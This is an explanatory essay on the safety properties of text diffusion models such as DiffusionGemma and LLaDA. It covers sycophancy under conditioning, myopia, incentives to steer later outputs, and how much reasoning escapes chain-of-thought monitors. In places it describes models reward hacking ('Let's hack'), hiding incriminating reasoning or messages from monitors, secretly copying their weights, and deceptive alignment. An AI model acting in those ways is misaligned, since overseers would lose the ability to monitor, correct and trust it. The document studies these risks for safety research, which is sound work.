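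Suppose that 5% of the authors in the training data are flatterers, who tell people what they want to hear, and the rest are honest. The ending "the user is delighted" follows 90% of the flatterers' texts and 20% of the honest authors' texts. If a user fixes that ending, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is now writing as a flatterer:

$$P(\text{flatterer} \mid \text{delighted}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.045}{0.235} \approx 0.19$$

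Out of 1,000 texts, 45 by flatterers and 190 by honest authors have this ending. Fixing the ending therefore raises the flatterers' share from 5% to about 19%, although the user never asked for flattery and may have wanted only a helpful answer. In the simulator framing, a flattering simulacrum is now more likely to be speaking from the first word.

The effect grows as the ending becomes rarer among honest authors. If only 1% of honest texts ended with a delighted user, fixing that ending would raise the flatterers' share to about 83%. The solution to alignment poses the same problem. The more a user insists on a result that trustworthy authors rarely achieve, the more likely the model is to infer an untrustworthy author.

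These figures assume a network that infers perfectly, but perfect inference is too hard with some endings. If the fixed ending is the hash of the phrase that should come before it, the network can't compute the phrase, so it will write something unrelated.

The effect of a fixed ending also depends on the type of diffusion. In LLaDA, a visible token counts as certain, so the user's ending has its full effect from the first step. DiffusionGemma's network has no way of marking a token as fixed. Its sampler would have to restore the ending after each step, and the network might treat a very short ending as noise while the rest of the canvas is still random. The ending also has to be on the canvas the model is currently writing, and each canvas is 256 tokens long. A user could therefore fix the end of a short reply, but the ending of a long one would have no influence on its first canvas.

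### The same inference from a prompt

An autoregressive model can't attend to an ending that comes after the word it is writing, but a prompt can include a description of the ending, such as "The following conversation left the user delighted." If such descriptions were always accurate and appeared above every conversation that ended well, the calculation would be the same and the flatterers' share would again be 19%.

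In practice, the description is weaker evidence than the ending itself, because people also write it above conversations that went badly. Suppose it appears above 90% of the texts with a delighted user and 30% of the others. It would then appear above 84% of the flatterers' texts and 42% of the honest ones, and the flatterers' share would rise only to about 10%. The model might also end the conversation with an annoyed user despite the description, which can't happen when the ending is fixed.

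A more exact method, which works with any model, is to generate many complete texts and keep only those with the desired ending. In the example, about one text in four would have that ending, and flatterers would have written 19% of those. Diffusion reduces the compute needed to condition on an ending, especially an exact sentence that would almost never appear by chance, but the inference is the same.

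Hubinger and colleagues also count some reinforcement learning as conditioning, provided a penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained predictions. A company that rewards replies that delight users could therefore make either kind of model more likely to write as a flatterer, even if no user fixes an ending.

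## Myopia: does the model act for the sake of later predictions?

A model is myopic if its learning or its choices serve only the present prediction, not that prediction's later effects. Pretraining on existing text doesn't reward a model for steering later text, whether the task is denoising or next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning does reward this, and DiffusionGemma went through it twice, first as Gemma 4 and then as a diffusion model. A stronger claim, that the network computes nothing at one position to help with predictions at another, is false for autoregressive transformers and even further from the truth for diffusion models.

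### Three claims under one name

"Myopia" has stood for at least three claims about language models, and each appealed to safety researchers for a different reason.

One claim is that each term in the loss scores a single prediction. A deceptive model has to give something up now to gain something later, and a loss made of separate terms seems never to reward that trade. This applies to next-token, masked and uniform-noise training, because each adds up log losses for individual tokens. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because a network can predict later events purely to get the present prediction right. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that predicting the next move in a chess game well probably involves working out how the opponent will respond several moves later.

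A model can also be myopic in its computation, meaning that what the network computes at a position serves only the prediction at that position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) suggest in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that such a model might be easier to understand, since everything it computed would bear directly on the next token. It might also be unable to use meaningless filler tokens for extra computation.

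The third is that training gives the model no incentive to affect its own later inputs, which the essay calls consequence-blindness. A model that disregards the effects of its outputs has no reason to acquire resources, resist shutdown or pretend to share its developers' aims. It could still produce harmful text when it simulates a power-seeking character. The training incentive also doesn't determine what the network learns, and the argument about deceptive alignment starts from this point.

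### Work done early for later tokens

In an autoregressive transformer, later positions attend to the vectors computed at earlier ones. Researchers can often predict tokens beyond the next one from those vectors, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the network computes information at one position that is useless there but will help at later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

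Training can produce pre-caching because the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the model became.

The first experiment used an artificial task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. It has to output $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers when the switch is on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the answer there, but it saves a lot of work at later positions. The normally trained network computed it at position $n$. With the switch on 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 after myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

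The effect was much smaller with ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. That version has 124 million parameters.

| Version of the network | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the normal network's loss by 2.05 and the myopic network's by 1.93, or 94% as much. Another test used a network that read the normal network's stored vectors but could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the normal network's, so preparing for later predictions makes the normal network only slightly worse at present ones. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit of access to earlier positions.

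These are small, old models, and the text samples were only 64 tokens long. Myopic training hurt performance more in larger models, in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports, without giving figures, that informal experiments at the company Conjecture found the same trend between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Today's models are far larger, so they probably do more pre-caching, but these results don't show how much more.

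In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its activations represented candidate rhyme words before it began the second line. Changing those activations changed how the line ended. This is planning, but it need not be pre-caching. A poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to fit, so knowing the rhyme also helps to predict those words.

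How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In experiments from *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation before an output mostly contained information about the next few tokens. On a task that models can solve by working backwards from the end, the computation contained much more information about distant tokens.

### Two positions and four gradients

A gradient measures how much a loss changes when a number inside the network changes, and it determines which way training moves that number. A text with two positions is enough to show which gradients attention allows.

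Suppose the network computes one number at each of two positions, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$. The prediction at each position is its own number, plus half the other position's number if it can attend to that position. The right answers are 3 and 4.5, and the loss is the squared error. The predictions are 1 and 2.5 with causal attention, and 2 and 2.5 with two-way attention.

| Gradient | Causal attention | Causal attention, myopic training | Two-way attention |
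|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at position 1, from $h_1$ | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Loss at position 1, from $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss at position 2, from $h_1$ | −2 | 0 (removed) | −2 |
| Loss at position 2, from $h_2$ | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A negative gradient means that raising the number lowers the loss. Under causal attention, the gradients on $h_1$ add up to −6, and a third of that comes from the loss at position 2. The computation at position 2 affects only its own loss, because position 1 can't attend to it. Under two-way attention no entry is zero, so training shapes every position's computation to lower the loss at every other position as well as its own.

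Masked models go furthest in using computation at one position to improve predictions at others. LLaDA's loss covers only the masked tokens, so the computation at a visible token's position is trained only to improve predictions at masked positions. Wu and colleagues' myopic training would leave the visible positions with no training signal. DiffusionGemma's loss covers all 256 positions in the canvas, so each has its own prediction to improve, but gradients still flow between positions in both directions.

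Local computation is therefore a poor basis for any safety argument about diffusion models. Planning ahead is also less surprising in these models, because the network computes the end of the canvas in the same pass as the beginning. Engels and colleagues could estimate the length of DiffusionGemma's reply from its predictions after a single denoising step.

### Preparing is different from steering

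A network can prepare for later predictions without trying to make them easier. A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates the difference with Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Suppose a model has to predict the tenth number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. The second prediction would be easy if the model had the ninth number, 34. It could pass 34 along by writing the first answer as 55.0000000000034.

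Pretraining doesn't reward that trick. When the network predicts the second number, its input contains the 55 from the real document, without the extra digits, so adding them would only make the first prediction worse. The network may well keep the 34 in its internal vectors, because the gradients do reward that. Pretraining therefore encourages the network to prepare internally for later predictions, but not to change the text.

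An invented example shows what a different kind of training would reward. Suppose 60% of documents on some subject open with A and 40% with B. The model can finish a text well 50% of the time if the text opens with A, and 95% if it opens with B.

| Probability of A and B | Average log loss on the opening | Finished texts that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.673 | 68% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 72.5% |
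| 10% and 90% | 1.424 | 90.5% |
| 0% and 100% | infinite | 95% |

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the model predicts the true frequencies. A reward for the finished text is highest when the model always opens with B, and each percentage point of probability it moves from A to B adds 0.45 points to its success rate. In pretraining, favouring B would not let the model avoid the difficult endings, because six documents in ten still open with A and the model has to predict the rest of them whatever probability it gave to their openings.

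In a diffusion model, "later" can mean further along in the text or in the denoising process. Plain denoising training doesn't reward the model for steering later predictions in either sense. Training scores one set of predictions for each corrupted text, so the network's guess at a high noise level never becomes its input at a lower one. During generation, the sampler does feed the network's guesses back to it, but training is over by then. LLaDA's pretraining is therefore as consequence-blind as GPT-3's.

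### When the outcome depends on the prediction

The reasoning so far assumes that predictions can't change what they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. In its example, a public prediction about the stock market can move the market. The paper calls a prediction a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after making it.

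Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will fail, and nervous customers then make the real probability $0.1 + 0.8p$.

| Published probability | Real probability afterwards | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 0.46 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 96% | 87% | 0.46 |

The honest forecast is 50%, the only fixed point, but it has the worst score in the table. A forecaster who wants the best score publishes about 4% or about 96%, because either one makes the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that when predictions affect outcomes, the reports with the best expected score usually don't match the forecaster's beliefs, so a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty.

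Training can remove the incentive to influence the outcome by treating the outcome as given, so that the forecaster gets no credit for changing it. Programmers do this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that blocks the training adjustment at a chosen point. Under this training, a forecaster who has published 20% sees a failure rate of 26%, raises the forecast to 26%, sees 31%, and continues until the forecast settles at 50%.

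The resulting forecasts are honest but may still do harm. If customers panic only when the forecast is bad, there may be one fixed point where the bank survives and another where it fails, and training could settle on either. The essay *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that forecasters trained this way may still bring about bad outcomes while finding a fixed point.

This problem arises for language models when they learn from text that they wrote or influenced. Documents from before the model existed are safe, but a growing share of internet text comes from language models. One model's writing probably affects its successor's training data only weakly and slowly. This effect is the same for both kinds of model, and it becomes much stronger when developers train a model directly on its own output.

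Such training can reward steering even with the ordinary log loss. In the A and B example, suppose a developer lets the model write many texts, keeps the good ones and trains the model to predict them. B makes up 56% of the good texts, so an accurate predictor now gives B a probability of 56%. If the model's success rates stay the same, this rises to 71% after a second round and 82% after a third. Each update still scores single predictions of existing text, so the claim about scoring holds, but keeping only the good texts favours openings that the model can finish well.

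### Whether gradients pass through self-conditioning

Self-conditioning feeds the network's previous predictions into the next denoising step, so it seems to let a model affect its own later inputs. Whether training rewards the model for doing so depends on one detail of the implementation.

Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) introduced the technique in *Analog Bits* for generating images and captions. In about half of the training examples, their network receives zeros in place of an earlier prediction. In the rest, it makes a prediction from the noisy input, then tries again with that prediction as an extra input. Training scores only the second attempt, and a stop-gradient prevents that score from adjusting the first. The network therefore learns to use its earlier predictions, but not to shape them for later use. Chen and colleagues mention that the stop-gradient also saves time, so the technique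 makes training less than 25% longer.

Without the stop-gradient, training would reward the first attempt for helping the second. The network could then learn something like the Fibonacci trick, hiding a message in small differences between the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Even then, steering the text itself would not lower the training loss.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a similar arrangement for its fine-tuning program, with self-conditioning in half of the examples and zeros in the others. The report doesn't specify whether gradients pass through the earlier prediction. Outsiders can check this in the program's open-source code, but its settings may differ from those of the original training.

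### DiffusionGemma's combined training stage

After learning to denoise real text, DiffusionGemma wrote good answers when it could take many denoising steps, but poor ones when it could take only a few. The next stage, which the developers call sampler distillation and reinforcement learning, was meant to make it faster and better at reasoning and code, where it was still weak.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here, both are the same network run under different conditions. As the teacher, it generates answers with a high limit on the number of steps and only mild sharpening of its probabilities. Training then uses the teacher's full denoising trajectories, the series of canvases from random tokens to finished text, both to make high-reward answers more likely and to let the network reach answers of that quality in fewer steps. The prompts cover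 general helpfulness, mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Average over GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Score | – | 10 points higher |
| Tokens per pass of the network | 5 | Nearly 20 |

The two aims reinforce each other. Training makes the network's predictions more certain, so the loop's stopping rule takes effect sooner. This shortens the teacher's own trajectories, so the network trains on progressively faster examples. The developers found it worth continuing training even after the reward had levelled off, because the model kept getting faster.

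The stage also fixed a failure. When the developers limited the earlier version to 48 steps, it often began a correct line of reasoning and then wrote the same token over and over. In one physics problem, it found the right answer, checked it several times and then filled the rest of its allowed output with closing brackets. A repeated token is easy to predict, so the entropy fell and the canvas passed the stopping rule. Rewarding only certainty and speed would have encouraged this, which is one reason to reward answer quality as well.

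In this stage the network learns from text that it wrote itself, so the premise behind consequence-blindness fails. However, the two halves of the objective, imitation and reward, push in different directions. If a teacher opens with A 60% of the time, pure imitation should leave the student at 60%. If the teacher sharpens its probabilities slightly, for instance by using a temperature of 0.8, it opens with A about 62% of the time. When each student copies its teacher and becomes the next one, the figure reaches 98% after ten rounds. Repeated self-imitation thus exaggerates whatever was already likely, while the reward favours B, the less likely opening, because it leads to better texts.

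This calculation is only an illustration, since the technical report doesn't give a formula for the joint objective. The developers do say that the objective systematically lowers the network's entropy. Training also made the answers nearly half as long as before, which they describe as an emergent effect. The network may have learned to steer towards text that it can finish quickly and well, or the earlier version's endless repetitions may have inflated its average answer length. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

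### The same incentive in autoregressive models

Reinforcement learning gives an autoregressive model the same reason to choose opening B. In the simplest version, the algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{k} \nabla \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the finished text, $a_k$ is a choice the model made, $s_k$ is what it had in front of it at the time, and $\pi$ is the probability it gave to that choice. Every choice gets credit for the final result, including results that came about much later. Gemma 4 had already had this kind of training when its developers turned it into DiffusionGemma, so the diffusion model may have inherited some tendency to steer.

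The main difference is what counts as a choice. For an autoregressive model, each $a_k$ is a token that stays in the text, where people can read it. If the same method treats every draw on a diffusion canvas as a choice, 12 denoising steps over 256 positions make about 3,000 choices, and many of the drawn tokens never appear in the finished text. Training could reward a token for its useful effect on the rest of the canvas, even if the sampler later replaces that token. The reward can also shape the self-conditioning vectors, because the program computes them from the same probabilities as the tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that a lot of training on outcomes might make a model's internal states much harder to interpret.

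DiffusionGemma is more like a next-token model when its replies are long. In a reply of sixteen canvases, the reward for the final answer also shapes the model's choices on the first canvas, whose text is fixed before the model starts the second. Across canvases, the model therefore has the same incentive as a next-token model to write something now that will help it later, and evidence of such writing stays in the text.

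Reinforcement learning often teaches autoregressive models to write longer reasoning, because the extra text raises their scores, but it made DiffusionGemma's replies shorter. That doesn't make DiffusionGemma more myopic, because its training emphasized speed, and a model can act for the sake of later predictions by reducing how many it has to make.

Researchers could test the A and B example with DiffusionGemma's fine-tuning program. They would train one copy by denoising on texts with known proportions of the two openings, then train a second copy further with a reward for good endings. The first copy should keep the original proportions, and the second should move towards B. Recording the probabilities at every denoising step would show whether the second copy prefers B from the start or switches to it once the ending begins to form.

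## How much reasoning can happen out of sight

An autoregressive transformer can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it has to write a token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. DiffusionGemma runs its network over the same canvas many times and carries vectors as well as tokens from one run to the next. In the worst case, it can do almost 29 times as much unbroken computation out of sight as Gemma 4. But experiments suggest that the vectors mostly contain guesses at the final text, and if people can read them, the two models can do nearly the same amount of hidden computation. That result depends on how Google DeepMind designed and trained this particular model.

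### Why long reasoning has to be written down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument for monitoring a model's chain of thought on the structure of transformers. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to an earlier layer only if the model writes a token, which enters at the first layer on the next pass. If a chain of reasoning needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model has to use the written text as working memory.

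The other premise is that people can understand this text. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model to use words in their usual senses, so its written reasoning tends to mean what it appears to mean. Reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer, which puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent. For example, models that cheat on tests have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

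Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy problem from habit, and later training could remove that habit. The need is more reliable because it comes from the architecture, but it applies only to tasks that are hard enough. They think many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would probably take enough planning to require written reasoning.

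Even then, a model could write down harmless reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the information is there but illegible, or the information is clear but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. The argument from limited depth addresses only the first failure, and only for long reasoning.

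The argument requires that whatever passes from one run of the network to the next is readable, but it doesn't require left-to-right order. A diffusion model could meet the readability requirement.

### Opaque serial depth

Layer count is a crude measure of how much a model can compute in one pass, since the amount of work done in a layer varies between designs. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth instead. They break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, then count the operations along the longest path from input to output. Operations that can run in parallel count once. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs of sums, then the final pair.

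Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer has depth 2 (a multiplication and an activation function). The second has depth 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function), and the output has depth 3, for a total of 9.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through anything people can read. For an autoregressive model, every written token breaks the path, so the longest unreadable path is a single pass of the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an earlier autoregressive model from Google DeepMind:

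$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. With 1,024 tokens this comes to 11,522, and with 131,072 tokens it comes to 11,662. A model that reads a context 128 times as long gains only about 1% more depth. Writing more reasoning adds a lot of serial computation overall, but all the extra computation goes through tokens.

Opaque serial depth grows much faster if the model can reason without tokens. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the network's last hidden state straight back into its first layer. If people can't read those states, a thousand such steps multiply the depth by about a thousand.

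These numbers are upper bounds because nobody can check every possible circuit for a shorter one. The definition has to limit the circuit's size, since a shallow circuit could otherwise replace any computation by looking up the answer in a huge table. The hardest part is deciding what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, and whether training pushed that state towards human language.

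### The calculation for DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues applied the measure to Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma with a context of 256,000 tokens. They treated finished text as readable and calculated DiffusionGemma's depth with and without the assumption that the state between denoising steps is readable too.

| | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
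| DiffusionGemma, readable state | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable state, 12 steps (estimate) | 160,356 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable state, 16 steps (estimate) | 210,096 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable state, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The longest unreadable path covers one denoising step if the state is readable and all of them if it is not. The published figures for one step and for 48 steps differ by exactly 47 times 12,435, so each additional step appears to add 12,435. The two estimates in the table use that number.

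DiffusionGemma's sampler can take at most 48 steps, but Engels and colleagues put the usual number at 12 to 16. Even if nobody can read anything between steps, the model's usual depth is therefore at most about a third of the worst case. Harder problems take more steps, however, so the depth is greatest on the problems where hidden reasoning would be most useful.

The comparison also probably understates DiffusionGemma's depth relative to Gemma 4's. The program that calculates these bounds counts the work of sorting tokens among Gemma 4's many small expert networks, although the sorting only saves time and is undone afterwards. This seems to be why the program gives the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 a higher depth than the 13,750 it gives the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no expert networks. Sorting a long context adds more depth than sorting a 256-token canvas, so it raises the baseline more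 than it raises each denoising step. If the program didn't count sorting, the worst-case ratio would probably be closer to 48, the number of denoising steps.

Longer replies from DiffusionGemma don't add to the opaque depth, because the model passes only the finished text from one canvas to the next and starts each canvas with its self-conditioning vectors at zero. An answer of sixteen canvases with twelve steps each takes 192 denoising steps, but no unreadable path is longer than twelve steps. In COCONUT, by contrast, the unreadable path keeps growing as the model reasons for longer.

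### What passes between denoising steps

| Kind of model | Example | State passed to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | LLaDA | Tokens and masks |
| Diffusion with self-conditioning | DiffusionGemma | Tokens and one vector per position |
| Continuous diffusion | Sigma | One vector per position |

A token from a vocabulary of 262,000 carries at most 18 bits of information, while a vector of, say, 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that passes on only tokens loses information between steps. The network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but the sampler keeps one token and discards the rest of the distribution.

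Plain masked diffusion is therefore about as deep as one pass of the network by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, however many steps it takes. But a readable state doesn't always explain the model's reasoning. An autoregressive chain of thought usually sets out reasons in an order people can follow, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that text diffusion may lose this property even at a similar depth.

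This formula gives DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors, which are weighted averages of token embeddings:

$$S^t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\ell^t}{\tau_t}\right) W_E$$

Here $\ell^t$ contains the network's raw scores for every token at every position in step $t$, $\tau_t$ is the temperature, and $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of $S^t$ is the average for one position.

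An average of embeddings always lies among them. If one token has nearly all the probability, the average is nearly identical to that token's embedding. As the temperature falls, the average moves closer to the most likely token's embedding. If the network gives "An" 60% and "A" 40%, the weights are 62% and 38% at a temperature of 0.8, and 73% and 27% at 0.4. COCONUT's hidden states have no such restriction and can point in directions that correspond to no word or mixture of words.

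The formula makes the vectors easier to read but doesn't guarantee that people can read them. An average can include thousands of tokens with tiny weights. A network could in principle use those weights as a code, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Zhou and colleagues proved that a continuous model, such as Yang and colleagues' Sigma, can in theory compute more than a model with the same network that passes only tokens from one step to the next. A continuous model can reproduce any looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before writing a token, by using one denoising step per loop. Zhou and colleagues add that continuous models have been harder to train in practice, partly because they must eventually turn their vectors back into words.

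People can sometimes read these vectors with simple tools, at least the final ones. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) replaced the decoders of two continuous models, ELF and AURORA, with a linear formula that handles each position separately. Given the final vectors, the formula chose the same token as the decoder 97.17% of the time for ELF and 95.74% for AURORA.

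At those rates, a 256-token passage would contain about seven to eleven mistakes. The mistakes were concentrated in numbers and rare words, which could be a problem for anyone checking a calculation. The rates are also for vectors the network has finished processing, while hidden reasoning would be in the earlier ones.

### What masked diffusion can compute

A model that passes only tokens between steps can still do more with several steps than with one. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how much more for an idealised masked model that can choose which positions to fill and replace tokens it filled in earlier.

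In eight steps, a diffusion model can work out whether a string of 256 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. It checks the symbols in pairs and writes 128 partial answers in the first step, combines those into 64 in the second, and continues until one answer remains. A simple chain of thought that updates the answer one symbol at a time needs about 256 steps. Both methods write roughly the same number of partial answers, but the diffusion model writes many of them at once.

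Svete and Sabharwal prove that a diffusion model can recognise every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can, using a number of denoising steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard assumptions, an autoregressive model can't recognise all these patterns in so few steps.

Some problems don't split up in this way. In the circuit value problem, for example, the task is to compute the output of a network of logic gates, and one gate's result may be needed to compute the next. Most experts believe that no parallel method solves such problems quickly in general, so a diffusion model would also need a long sequence of steps. DiffusionGemma takes at most 48 steps per canvas, so a long enough sequence would have to continue onto further canvases, passing through finished text.

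If the number of steps stays fixed while the problems grow, the idealised model can do no more than a transformer can in a single pass. This limit concerns ever longer inputs, so we can't infer from it what DiffusionGemma can do in twelve steps on 256 positions. DiffusionGemma could still do considerable work in parallel on a canvas of that size.

The order in which a masked model fills in positions also affects how much it gains from taking several steps. If the order is random and the model predicts every position perfectly, the extra steps add nothing, because the sampler might fill in the final answer first, and the model would then have to get it straight from the question. To benefit from the extra steps, the model has to solve the easy parts first.

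Svete and Sabharwal also show that, because their masked model passes on only tokens, it has to write out what a looped transformer keeps in its internal vectors. If those vectors have $D$ numbers, the masked model needs about $D$ times as many positions to imitate the looped one. This helps monitoring because the intermediate results have to appear on the canvas. But nothing in the proof requires them to look like ordinary language, so here too training has to make the second premise of the monitoring argument true.

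### Testing whether the vectors are readable

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the information in its vectors DiffusionGemma needs. Before computing each vector, they kept the probabilities of a few likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. This destroys any information encoded in the small weights. They then ran the altered model on programming tasks, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

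For example, suppose the network gives "An" 60%, "A" 25% and "The" 5%, and splits the last 10% among tokens with less than 3% each. With a threshold of 3%, the first three tokens keep their weights, and all the others split the remaining 10% equally.

The model did as well as before when Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores. The network was also never trained on the even spread over thousands of unrelated tokens, so the test may exaggerate how much the network relies on the discarded information.

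A short list of words at each position is much easier to inspect than a vector, but the words might still mean something unexpected. To check this, Engels and colleagues generated replies to 800 real user prompts. They compared the tokens that would survive each limit with the finished text and sorted them into five groups:

- the token that finally appeared at that position
- a token that finally appeared up to ten positions away
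- a token similar in meaning to the final one at that position
- a token similar in meaning to a final one nearby
- anything else

With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four groups, even in the earliest denoising steps. The network was mostly predicting the text's content, sometimes without predicting exactly where a word would go.

The groups are broad, but too narrow for chance to explain the result. "Similar" means among the 50 nearest tokens in the embedding table. With ten positions on each side, the first four groups can cover at most $21 \times 51 = 1{,}071$ different tokens, or about 0.4% of the vocabulary. Common words and punctuation are easier to match than this percentage suggests, because a comma or "the" appears in almost any stretch of 21 tokens.

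The eight-token limit gave a less clear result. Late in generation, the network is often almost certain of one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary, so many of those seven matched nothing in the finished text. The unmatched tokens are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3% threshold gives better evidence because it removes these tokens without much loss in the scores.

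The first experiment used hard problems and showed that the model could do without most of the information in its vectors. The second showed that the surviving tokens were mostly guesses at the text, but it used ordinary chat prompts. Neither shows what the surviving tokens are on hard problems, where computing something it doesn't write down would help a model most. Repeating the second experiment on competition mathematics would be an easy way to find out.

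### When the best guess is enough

In August 2026, other researchers repeated the first experiment and found that DiffusionGemma usually needed only the single most likely token in each vector. With the normal sampler, this limit hurt its scores badly, but this was because the model often got stuck repeating one token until it ran out of space. A gentler sampler largely prevented this by allowing 96 steps instead of 48, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 rather than from 0.8 to 0.4, and cutting the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02.

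This strengthens the case that the vectors are readable. If the best guess is enough, the state between steps is little more than two tokens per position, the one on the canvas and the network's current best guess. The gentler sampler is slower, though, and the result applies to the tasks the researchers tested.

They also looked for tasks in which the less likely tokens matter, and found two. In one, the model had to choose a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally chose G and J. Partway through denoising, the researchers added some probability to H in the vector for the first letter, but kept G the most likely. One step later, the model's answer for the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

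When the researchers added several letters at once, the probabilities of all the matching answers tended to rise together, more often than chance would explain. The network seems to have been computing several answers in parallel, although the canvas can show only one letter per position.

Shifting a letter by three places is especially easy to do on a mixture of letters. If the network represents the alphabet as points on a circle, rotating the circle shifts every letter, and rotating a mixture of letters gives the mixture of the shifted letters. The researchers found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute values, which don't work this way. DiffusionGemma may therefore be able to calculate with several possibilities at once only when the calculation is very simple.

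The letter experiment depended on the researchers' interference, but in the other case the model used the less likely tokens on its own. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, it first filled the canvas with "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". "All for one and one for all" started with almost no probability, became more likely over several steps and then replaced the first phrase. When the researchers removed the second phrase from the vectors early enough, the switch didn't happen.

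The second phrase appeared on the canvas only after it had overtaken the first, but someone reading all the likely tokens could have seen it becoming more probable before then. In both cases the vectors held mixtures of recognisable words, and the researchers found no sign of complicated reasoning that people couldn't read.

### Whether to count the vectors as readable

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, take a stricter view. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They want a measure that a company can apply before it trains a model, so they can't rely on tests of the finished product. Under their rules, a state counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

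- the model learned to produce it from human language or other media that people understand
- it contains only tokens whose meanings came from that training
- later training did not turn it into a code for some other kind of data
- no gradients passed back through it during training

LLaDA counts as shallow because its tokens meet the conditions. The vectors in DiffusionGemma and in continuous diffusion models do not meet them, because a weighted mixture of embeddings is not a token that the model learned from text. By this standard, DiffusionGemma's depth is many times that of an autoregressive model, regardless of the experimental results.

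Sheffield and colleagues welcome the work on reading DiffusionGemma's vectors but doubt that such methods can fully replace a written chain of thought. They also expect the methods to work less well on larger models, though they give no measurements to support this. The DiffusionGemma results neither confirm nor refute that prediction, because they come from a single model of moderate size.

Their rules may also be too lenient on plain masked diffusion. They suspect its reasoning will be less legible than left-to-right text, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning, because the model can spread its reasoning across the whole canvas. To address this, they consider limiting how much text a model may write in one pass. A sentence at a time seems fine to them, but 10,000 tokens seems worrying. DiffusionGemma's canvas of 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, is in between.

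The experiments are better evidence about the released DiffusionGemma than a rule about its design, because they measure what its vectors contain. The rule is more useful to a company choosing what to build next, because a new model could use the same kind of vectors very differently, and the company would find out only after paying to train it.

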